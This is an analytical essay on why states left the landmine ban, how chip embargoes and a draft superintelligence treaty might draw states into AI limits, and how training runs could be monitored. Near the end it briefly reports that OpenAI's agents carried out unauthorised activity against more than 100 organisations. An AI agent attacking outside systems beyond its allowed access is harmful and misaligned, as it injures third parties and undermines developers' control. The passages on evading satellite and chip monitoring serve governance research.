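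It was also easier for the states to leave together. Lithuania had already left the treaty banning cluster munitions, 12 days before the ministers' statement. In its notice of that withdrawal (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2024), Lithuania recalled that it had joined early in the hope that the rest of the region would follow, but the other four states never did. Responsible Statecraft's *What use is a mine ban treaty if signers at war change* argues that allies' muted response to the cluster munitions withdrawal showed other governments that leaving had few consequences. The timing is consistent with this, but the five states had a common reason to act at about the same time even without that example.

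### How a threatening neighbour raises the cost of a ban

A simple inequality shows why a government might accept a ban on a weapon and later abandon it. Let *b* be what a state gains from membership, such as good standing with other members and less danger to its own civilians. Let *m* be what it loses by not having the weapon if an enemy invades, and *p* the probability of an invasion. Staying in is worthwhile while

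*b* > *p* × *m*

Suppose *b* is 2 and *m* is 100. If the state thinks the chance of invasion is 1 per cent, its expected loss from the ban is 1, which is less than *b*, so it stays. If it comes to think the chance is 5 per cent, the expected loss rises to 5 and it leaves, although neither the treaty nor the weapon has changed. The expected loss is larger if having mines would have made an invasion less likely.

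Unlike the landmine ban, the Montreal Protocol did not put its members at a military disadvantage, though a neighbour that kept making CFCs might undersell its competitors.

The inequality also suggests that Poland's complaint about asymmetry was only partly right. A state gives up more by keeping the ban when it is more likely to be invaded, and that likelihood does not depend much on whether the invader belongs to the treaty. Russia was already outside the treaty, with millions of mines stockpiled, when the five states joined between 2003 and 2012. Belarus, which Poland's notice also names as a threat, is a party to the treaty.

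Russia seems to have influenced the five states mainly by invading Ukraine in 2022. Its neighbours would have had almost as much reason to want antipersonnel mines if Russia had destroyed all of its own but still invaded. Russia's success with minefields in 2023 also mattered, and its refusal to join the ban made leaving easier to justify.

### Why Norway stayed

Norway borders Russia too, but it has stayed in the treaty and was among at least 22 parties that expressed concern about the withdrawals. In April 2025 its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said Norway regretted Finland's decision. He argued that if members weakened their commitment, the stigma against mines would fade and armed groups elsewhere would find it easier to use them.

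Norway probably also loses less by giving up mines. Its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the thinly populated far north, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long. A Russian attack on Norway would depend heavily on ships and aircraft, which antipersonnel mines cannot stop. Norway's *m* in the inequality would therefore be smaller. If it were 20 instead of 100, the expected loss from the ban at a 5 per cent chance of invasion would be only 1, and a state that gained 2 from membership would stay.

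Norway's reputation is also more closely tied to the ban. It hosted the final negotiations in 1997, helps to pay for the Monitor, and in 2025 chaired a group studying a fund to help parties clear their mines, so leaving would hurt its standing more than it hurt Poland's. Norway's choice shows that a government could share a border with Russia, take the threat seriously and still keep the ban. We can't tell from it whether geography or reputation mattered more, because Norway differs from Finland in both.

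### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because Article 20 would have kept it in the treaty until its war with Russia ended. Instead, on 18 July 2025, it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The one-sentence notice, in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties without naming an article.

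According to the Monitor, the fuller argument that accompanied the Ukrainian bill was based on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which sometimes allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The argument was that Ukraine had relied on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, when it signed the mine ban in 1999, and that Russia's invasion had removed a basis of its consent.

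Human Rights Watch (2025) considers Ukraine's suspension unlawful because the treaty's prohibitions apply during armed conflict. Parties promise never "under any circumstances" to use antipersonnel mines, and they cannot join with reservations. Article 62 is also too narrow for Ukraine's case. It covers only a change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee and that radically transforms the obligations a state still has to perform. The negotiators plainly foresaw wars, since they were banning a weapon, and the duty not to lay mines was the same in 2025 as when Ukraine joined. According to Responsible Statecraft, the negotiators even considered and rejected letting a party suspend the ban during a conflict with a non-party.

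The Monitor adds that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out the use of Article 62 during armed conflict. This overstates Article 73, which only leaves open what effect the outbreak of hostilities has on treaties. But the case against the suspension is strong enough without this argument.

More than ten governments, including Austria, France, Norway and Britain, sent the United Nations objections or other messages opposing Ukraine's suspension of the treaty. Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must normally give the other parties at least three months to object, and if any do, all the parties must seek a settlement. Ukraine had declared its suspension effective from the day before it notified anyone. A senior United Nations official left the dispute to the parties, who met in Geneva that December. They agreed in their final report that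 the treaty "does not allow suspension of its operation" and still referred to Ukraine as a party.

The decision upheld the rule but has not stopped Ukraine from using mines. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has since acquired, made and used newly assembled antipersonnel mines, including some delivered by drone. Many of the objecting governments were also supporting Ukraine's defence. Responsible Statecraft, which supports the ban, says the treaty's defenders in Geneva were trying to protect the rule without condemning Ukraine.

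The withdrawal clause therefore allowed Poland, which was at peace, to leave the treaty and plan to make millions of mines, while Ukraine, which Russia had invaded, could not lawfully make any.

### New mines and a new member

The National (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from domestic manufacturers. Production could begin as early as the end of 2026, according to the 2026 edition of the Monitor, quoted in Common Dreams. The planned total is more than 20 mines for every metre of Poland's borders with Russia and Belarus, so Poland may want large reserves or plan to sell some to allies. It would also equal more than a quarter of the number of mines that parties have destroyed under the treaty.

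Finland plans to start making one million antipersonnel mines in 2028, the same number it finished destroying in August 2015. Poland finished destroying a little over a million in April 2016, according to ReliefWeb, which also says that neither country has had much public discussion of where its army would lay new mines or how it would keep civilians away. Finland and Poland were the last European Union members to join the treaty and now have the largest production plans. Their late entry suggests that they had always found the ban harder to accept than most members did.

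Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026) says that Lithuania has begun talks with Poland and Ukraine about producing mines, and that Latvia reportedly hopes to buy mines with European Union money. LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) cites a July 2025 Reuters report that Finland and Lithuania also aimed to supply Ukraine. As former parties to the ban, these states can lawfully sell mines, but Ukraine cannot lawfully accept them.

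Lebanon, by contrast, joined the treaty, which became binding on it on 1 November 2026, according to Humanity & Inclusion. Its neighbours, Israel and Syria, remain outside. By joining during a war, Lebanon accepted that it might be unable to leave until the fighting ended. The treaty's president called the decision a "clear and timely message" about protecting civilians, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty, Reinforcing International Norm in Challenging Times* (2026).

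Lebanon's accession shows that a state can join the ban even when an armed neighbour stays outside it. But Lebanon probably loses much less by accepting the ban than Finland would. Its army had little chance of stopping Israel's much stronger forces with antipersonnel mines, and old minefields already endanger Lebanese farmers. Lebanon's accession is therefore a small gain for the treaty compared with the loss of two states that plan to make 16 million mines.

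### Whether a partial ban can be worse than none

The withdrawals revived a general objection to partial treaties, which is that a ban restrains only governments that keep their promises, while the most aggressive ones stay outside or cheat. If complying leaves a country relatively weaker, and that makes an attack more likely or more successful, its people could end up worse off than without a ban. A government that sees the danger coming can leave, but it cannot replace its weapons at once. Finland will not start making mines until two years after its withdrawal took effect.

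Ukraine is the most obvious example of a state that joined the ban and was then invaded by a non-party, but it never fully disarmed. It was supposed to destroy its stockpile by June 2010 and still has not. There is also no sign that the state of Ukraine's mine stocks influenced Russia's decision to invade. The five states that left had gone years without antipersonnel mines ready for use, and nobody attacked them.

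It is also uncertain how much the ban weakens an army. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International complained that nobody had produced data during Poland's withdrawal showing that antipersonnel mines had stopped Russian troops, Portal Obronny reports. These mines mainly make it harder for soldiers on foot to clear a path through antivehicle mines, which the treaty allows. An army without antipersonnel mines is at some disadvantage, but probably would not lose a war because of it.

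Defenders of the treaty reply that casualties, stockpiles and trade fell for two decades even though the major military powers stayed outside it. The evidence supports them on the parties' stockpiles, but only partly on trade, because most export halts began before the treaty. In addition, Human Rights Watch counts 32 parties that have cleared all their known minefields, most recently Oman in 2025 and Croatia in 2026.

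The claim about casualties is weaker. The Monitor recorded about 9,000 in 1999 and about 3,300 in 2013, but the number rose sharply after that with the wars in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere. It fell to about 4,700 in 2022 and rose to 6,929 in 2025. These totals include people hurt by improvised mines and unexploded shells, so they are only a rough measure of how well the ban works. They also don't show that the withdrawals have killed anyone, because the first three states left only four days before the end of 2025. About half of that year's casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the ban.

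Even where the reply is right, it does not fully answer Poland's objection. The treaty has most helped people in formerly mined countries such as Mozambique, while its military disadvantages fall mainly on states that fear invasion. A treaty can be much better than none for its members as a whole and still leave one of them worse off.

The five states that left have so far lost fairly little by having joined the ban. They went without a useful but seldom decisive weapon, could leave when they changed their minds, and did not have to fight in the meantime. Ukraine is a harder case because it could not lawfully leave, but it used mines anyway and kept its allies' support. On this evidence, the landmine ban was no worse than no ban. The objection would be much stronger against a partial ban on a weapon that could decide a war, because a member might be defeated before it could rearm.

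## Whether access to chips and models could draw states into an AI agreement

South Korea, China and India joined the Montreal Protocol, which required them to give up CFCs, at least partly because its members controlled their export markets or could pay for new equipment. A government would need a stronger reason to join a partial AI agreement if frontier AI turns out to be a weapon that could decide a war. But AI developers also depend on things that a few countries control, especially the chips that train and run the most capable models.

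### What a coalition could withhold or offer

Very few companies can make these chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and that TSMC in Taiwan has around 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced processors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and an American one dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need.

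| Good | Who controls most of it | What an outsider could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | American designers and TSMC | Existing stocks, smuggled chips, Chinese chips |
| Chip-making equipment | Dutch, American and Japanese companies | Older machines, Chinese equipment |
| Cloud computing | American and Chinese companies | Its own data centres, if it can get chips |
| Closed models, which users reach only through the developer | American developers | Open-weight models |
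| Customers for AI services | The United States, the European Union and China | Its home market and other non-parties |

Chips come closest to the goods covered by the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, because they are physical objects that customs officers can inspect and buyers need new ones every few years. A coalition would find it much harder to restrict trade in goods made with a non-party's AI, because a car designed with a forbidden model looks like any other car. The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up a ban on products made with CFCs for a similar reason.

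A coalition that wanted to withhold chips would almost certainly need American support. In principle the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could cut off even the United States from new chips. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, gets its ultraviolet light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego.

### A draft agreement with a chip embargo

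Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. It believes that superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like today's methods. Their November 2025 draft agreement would halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

The draft limits training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. Parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would have covered some existing models.

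Parties would also have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the lower limit but would have trouble reaching the upper one.

The coalition would normally approve sales of AI chips between parties and refuse sales to non-parties. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between parties, would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Parties would also need authorisation to sell non-parties any other reasonably modern computer chips, including those in phones and laptops. The coalition could use this power to threaten a large part of a non-party's electronics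 trade.

A non-party could still rent monitored chips in a party's data centre. The parties could also end these rentals and cut non-parties off from AI models, according to notes on the draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders. The draft has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's exemption for outsiders that met its limits, so a non-party could not own a large cluster of AI chips however carefully it behaved.

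Taiwan would be the most awkward case. It probably could not join, just as it could not join the Montreal Protocol, yet its factories would supply the whole coalition. The draft proposes copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections of those facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

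Under the harshest provision, parties could, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data centres of a state that came close to building superintelligence, whether or not it had joined. The landmine, test ban and ozone treaties have no comparable provision. Parties would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a non-party would not be bound by that promise and could retaliate.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, has also suggested rewards for joining. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. This is the nearest equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, although the team has not proposed a budget. Such rewards might persuade a country with no frontier developers, which would give up little by joining, but they would do much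 less to persuade the United States or China. No one can calculate a fair price for a lead in AI, whereas a refrigerator maker could list what it cost to stop using CFCs.

Joining would also bring most governments little influence. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council, and could amend the agreement whenever they both agreed. Other parties could only make recommendations unless the council admitted them as members. In 1990, by contrast, China and India obtained a rule that let developing countries as a group block stricter limits on CFCs.

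A state that wanted to leave would also have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Poland had to give only six months' notice to leave the landmine ban, and could then start making mines straight away. A strict exit rule would help hold the coalition together but make governments more reluctant to join.

### What American export controls have achieved

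The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 7 October 2022, as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, recounts. The bureau said at the time that it wanted to limit China's ability to buy and make high-end chips with military uses. These controls are the best available evidence of what a chip embargo can do, but they offer little evidence of whether an embargo can persuade a state to join an agreement, because Washington has not offered to lift them in return for Chinese limits on AI. South Korea, by contrast, could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade bans by joining it.

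The Biden administration came closer to an offer with a rule it issued in January 2025. The rule was meant to give access to the most advanced American models and to large chip clusters to "entities and destinations willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026, so no one knows how many countries would have accepted the terms.

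In January 2026 the administration relaxed its controls on chip exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security had by default refused licences for chips as good as Nvidia's H200, but began to consider them case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of that chip's shipments to American customers, according to the Federal Register.

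Chinese companies ordered few H200s. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attributed this to China's effort to develop its own chips, in which he thought it was "probably many years behind". If he is right about the motive, China would rather have worse chips than depend on a supplier that might cut it off again. But the conditions on the sales may also have deterred buyers, and some Chinese companies could already rent better chips abroad.

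Overseas data centres have become a major source of computing power for China. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that they could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Singh also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy.

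Smuggling has weakened the controls further. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000. The United States also suspects Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

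On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to close some of these gaps. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that suppliers anywhere now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to computing power equal to about 750 H100s or more. Shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand generally need a licence as well, because American officials think buyers there are more likely to divert chips. It is too early to know how well the rule works.

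The controls seem to have influenced countries that import chips more than they have influenced China. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Like South Korea in 1992, Malaysia and the Emirates depended on foreign trade for an industry they wanted to expand. Neither had to give up developing AI, however, so these cases do not show that the threat of losing chips would persuade a state to do so.

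China can make some chips of its own. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the American export-control bureau, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia sells millions of chips a year, most of them more powerful. Four years of controls therefore left China far behind in production, but they also gave it a strong reason to catch up. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump made this point in November 2026, saying of the Chinese, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

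The gap between models is much smaller. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. Neither estimate covers models released since early 2026, and neither shows that the controls failed, because China might have been level or ahead without them. A country short of chips may also be able to train one excellent model but not to run it for many users.

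China can also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans did little harm to its first members, but a coalition that cut off China would lose minerals its industries need.

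### The ten-country example with a rival's advantage

In the earlier ten-country example, a country that gave up CFCs lost 6, every country gained 1, and each broken trade link cost both sides 1. A country gained by joining once eight of the other nine were members. Now suppose that the countries are giving up frontier AI, and that a country outside the agreement gains an advantage over its rivals worth 10. Joining means giving up this advantage too, so it costs 16 instead of 6. If *k* of the other nine have joined, joining changes a country's payoff by

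(*k* + 1) − 16 − (9 − *k*) = 2*k* − 24

Even if the other nine countries are members, the tenth loses 6 by joining. An agreement among all ten would not last, because any member could gain 6 by leaving. All ten might prefer such an agreement to an open race, since an advantage over rivals disappears when everyone has it, but each would do best as the only country outside.

The coalition could respond with a larger penalty. The table shows how much a country gains or loses by joining if each broken trade link costs 1, 2 or 3.

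| Other countries inside (*k*) | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −16 | −17 | −18 |
| 7 | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| 8 | −8 | −1 | 6 |
| 9 | −6 | 3 | 12 |

A penalty of 2 brings in only the last country. With a penalty of 3, a country again gains by joining once eight others are inside, but the penalty also hurts members. If two countries refuse to join, the eight members lose 6 each in trade, or 48 altogether, and the losses continue until the holdouts join or the coalition drops the penalty.

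Rewards could replace part of the penalty. With a penalty of 1, the last country to join would need a benefit worth more than 6, and a country joining eight others would need more than 8. Access to supervised computing clusters might be worth that much to a country with few chips, but hardly to one with plenty.

A chip embargo could also reduce the advantage of staying out. If an outsider without new chips could build only mediocre AI, the advantage might be worth 3 instead of 10. Joining would then mean giving up 9, and with a penalty of 1 the last country would gain 1 overall by joining. For a state with few chips of its own, this effect could matter more than the lost trade.

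An embargo would matter much less to a state that already had many chips, because it would not take those away. By the draft's figures for training speed, a country with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit, in about 12 days. Real training runs are less efficient, but such a state could still finish many runs of that size before its chips wore out. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans could work even if they took years to have their full effect, because nobody could win a decisive advantage by making CFCs in the meantime.

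The institute's researchers would reject the assumption that staying out brings an advantage at all, since they expect superintelligence to kill its makers along with everyone else. A government need not be so certain to agree with them. Suppose that the other nine countries have joined, and that the last one thinks its own project has a 90 per cent chance of yielding the advantage of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost it 200. The project is then worth

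0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11

A government that believed this would have good reason to join even without a trade ban, but one that put the risk at 1 per cent would still value the project at almost 8. The leading governments' beliefs about the danger could therefore matter more than any penalty a coalition could bear to impose.

### Algorithms, published models and researchers

Even an embargo that kept every new chip from non-parties would become less effective as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could then train it in a week, and a party would not have to report the chips or the training run.

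The draft therefore also bans research on better training methods, but non-parties would be free to continue it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that a state with few chips would need many years to make up for the coalition's advantage in computing power. This is plausible, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the historical estimate comes from a period when the industry was hiring rapidly and buying ever more chips. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, which is equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Such advances would make it easier to stay out of an agreement, unlike the substitutes for CFCs, which made joining cheaper.

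Open-weight models are another source of leakage. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the parameters of many of them. Anyone with a copy can keep it, so the draft does not prohibit using these models. It limits only their further training, to 10²³ FLOP. A non-party could train a model past that limit and publish the improved version, which people in member states could then download.

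The coalition could forbid its own companies to offer such a model, but it would have trouble stopping private copying. Singh reports that Chinese developers already fear the United States will restrict their open-weight models. Free models also make access to closed ones a weaker reward for joining. If the best open-weight model is only a few months behind the best closed one, losing access to the closed one may matter little to a state. The coalition would have more to offer if the gap widened. Whichever large model a country used, it would still need many chips to run it for millions of users.

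Researchers can move too. Scher and colleagues estimate that around 5,000 work at the leading AI companies. They also cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. A non-party could hire a useful share of either group. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes making it illegal for citizens of member states to help forbidden research anywhere, threatening violators with arrest, and paying former AI developers to do safer work. Governments already restrict what nuclear scientists may share. But many AI researchers now work outside their home countries, and a state seeking their skills could offer them citizenship and protection.

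Few CFC producers seem to have moved abroad to escape the Montreal Protocol, but AI companies would have more reason to move. An AI company in a state outside the agreement could serve customers almost anywhere over the internet, at lower cost than rivals that had to undergo inspections. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes import bans on such services. These bans would work better against companies that need paying customers in member states than against a government that wanted the AI for its own army.

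### Whether the United States and China would be enough

Scher and colleagues think a coalition could solve most of these problems if the United States and China both led it and took the danger seriously. They concede that an agreement between the two alone would not be enough, because without enforcement elsewhere the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. But they expect that nearly all other states would join, and that the coalition could suppress dangerous projects in those that did not.

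The MIRI Technical Governance Team bases much of its case on chips. Most countries that own many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. If those two had the support of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, countries outside the agreement could not make comparable chips for a long time, and their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

The ten-country example understates the power of such a coalition because it treats all countries as equal. Losing trade with both the United States and China would hurt most countries far more than losing trade with two average ones. They would also gain less by staying out, because they could not buy the chips they would need to build AI beyond the agreement's limits. A country such as France or the United Arab Emirates would then be in much the same position as South Korea in 1992. Russia has endured severe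 sanctions and might not join under trade pressure, but it makes no competitive AI chips, so the coalition could restrict its AI even if it stayed out.

The argument is much weaker as an account of how the coalition would begin. Neither the United States nor China could easily punish the other into joining, since each has a huge home market and can withhold things the other needs. No third country could offer either of them enough to make up for giving up a lead in AI. Each would have to join because it feared the technology, or because the other was willing to stop at the same time. The draft acknowledges that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough.

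The United States and China have since agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", in September 2026, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and that this would not affect their competition. That agreement does not require either country to train smaller models or give up chips. The United States had announced its new restrictions on Chinese access to chips three days before the two leaders met.

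## Whether monitoring, stigma and mutual restraint could reach AI developers outside an agreement

Withholding chips would put the most pressure on countries that import them, and much less on the United States and China. Stigma and mutual restraint can sometimes influence governments that are hard to punish or pay. Disapproval affected what American presidents promised about landmines, and China stopped testing nuclear weapons even though it still wanted to test. But both depend on monitoring, and AI development is much harder to observe than a large nuclear test.

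### What satellites and sales records can find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and estimated how large a cluster of AI chips must be for outsiders to notice it. Their estimate was about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which use some 10 megawatts of electricity. A site that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

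Whether satellite monitoring is good enough depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Four of the eight proposals name a maximum for a single training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long chips running at full speed would take to reach each figure. Real training runs might take two or three times as long.

| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
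|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 317 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 4 months |

Satellites could help enforce a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a developer would need a very large site to exceed it quickly. They would help little with the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues, which a developer could exceed within a year using a container of chips. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. A state outside the agreement would also have no duty to declare its chips.

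The figure of 10,000 chips also rests on a single analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. A program that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody had tried to hide the data centres in the sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records would not be enough to identify such sites, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load day and night.

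Sales records are more revealing. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for. A tenth of those would be enough for a cluster of 100,000 chips. New chips are easier to follow because few factories make them. If parties controlled those factories, they could record where every new chip went without asking the buyer's government, and would only have to search for the chips that already existed.

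Most other methods need the consent of the state being monitored. Aircraft need permission to fly over it, and power records have to come from its electricity companies. Inspectors, cameras and monitoring devices need access to the building. Seismometers in a neighbouring country can detect nuclear tests, but outsiders monitoring an AI developer in a non-party state would have to rely on satellites, chip sales, spies and whistleblowers.

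### Why a training run is unlike a nuclear test

Finding a data centre does not reveal what it is being used for. From outside, a data centre training a more powerful model looks "exactly like one answering questions about recipes", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Even inspectors inside the building would struggle to recognise dangerous work. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call a direct ban on dangerous AI "currently intractable", because people understand the dangers too poorly to define what counts as dangerous AI. They propose checking instead that chips are not being used for large training runs.

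Special hardware might make that check less intrusive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips that could certify how much computation and data a training run had used. Inspectors could then try to match every published model to a certified run. A model without a match would be evidence of secret training, much as radioactive xenon is evidence that an explosion was nuclear. But a government that trained a model for its army would have no reason to publish it, and Aarne and Petrie concede that the method reveals nothing about data centres without the hardware.

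A developer can also spread a training run over several sites. Baker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that developers are getting better at this, which makes them harder to find by looking for large clusters. Ten buildings with 1,000 chips each could do roughly the work of one with 10,000, and none would stand out in a satellite image. Whistleblowers and records of who had handled each chip could still expose such a project.

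Research on better training methods would be even harder to monitor, because much of it needs few chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its research ban. Parties could not demand interviews in a state outside the agreement, and a researcher in a closed state who reported a secret project would take a great risk. Better training methods would also make large data centres less necessary, and so weaken the monitoring of everything else.

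A training run lasts for weeks or months and produces nothing like the seismic waves of a nuclear test. It may not have a clear beginning, because developers often continue training an existing model. The secret production of CFC-11 in China was also a continuing activity, but it released a gas that chemists abroad could measure, and a training run does not. Other countries will often learn what a training run has achieved only when the developer releases the model, and they may never learn it if the developer keeps the model secret.

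The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests. An AI agreement could likewise restrict large data centres and new chips and leave out what nobody can observe. But after 1963 the nuclear powers moved their tests underground and carried out hundreds more. Developers might respond to a limit on large sites by building many small ones.

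### What there would be to stigmatise

If an agreement limited training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, the public could rarely tell whether anyone had broken the rule, and the 1996 protocol on mines had the same weakness. Campaigners against landmines could show people a mine and someone it had injured, but a training run above the limit injures nobody, and a slightly smaller one would be legal. The limit would probably have to fall as training methods improved, and its supporters disagree about the right figure by a factor of a thousand.

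The most identifiable victims of frontier development so far are organisations whose computers AI agents have attacked. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These incidents could usefully stigmatise developers for losing control of their systems. But they show only that a company should contain the models it has, not that building more capable ones is wrong.

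People who fear that AI could cause human extinction are worried about future victims. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Fear of future harm can be enough to create a stigma, since much of the opposition to nuclear tests comes from fear of a war that has not happened. But people also know what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima, and no AI disaster has given them a comparable example.

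More than a billion people now use AI, so a campaign against the technology as a whole would have little chance, but that does not rule out a narrower one. Hundreds of millions of households had refrigerators that used CFCs, and under the Montreal Protocol manufacturers replaced the chemical while people kept refrigeration. The draft by Scher and colleagues would similarly preserve access to existing AI while stopping the development of more capable systems. But a refrigerator without CFCs still keeps food cold, whereas many AI customers want the greater capability that the draft would prevent.

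The Trump administration has also made such a campaign harder to word by calling all AI "super intelligence", because Americans who hear that superintelligence should be illegal may now think of chatbots. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump described super intelligence as "almost completely good", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

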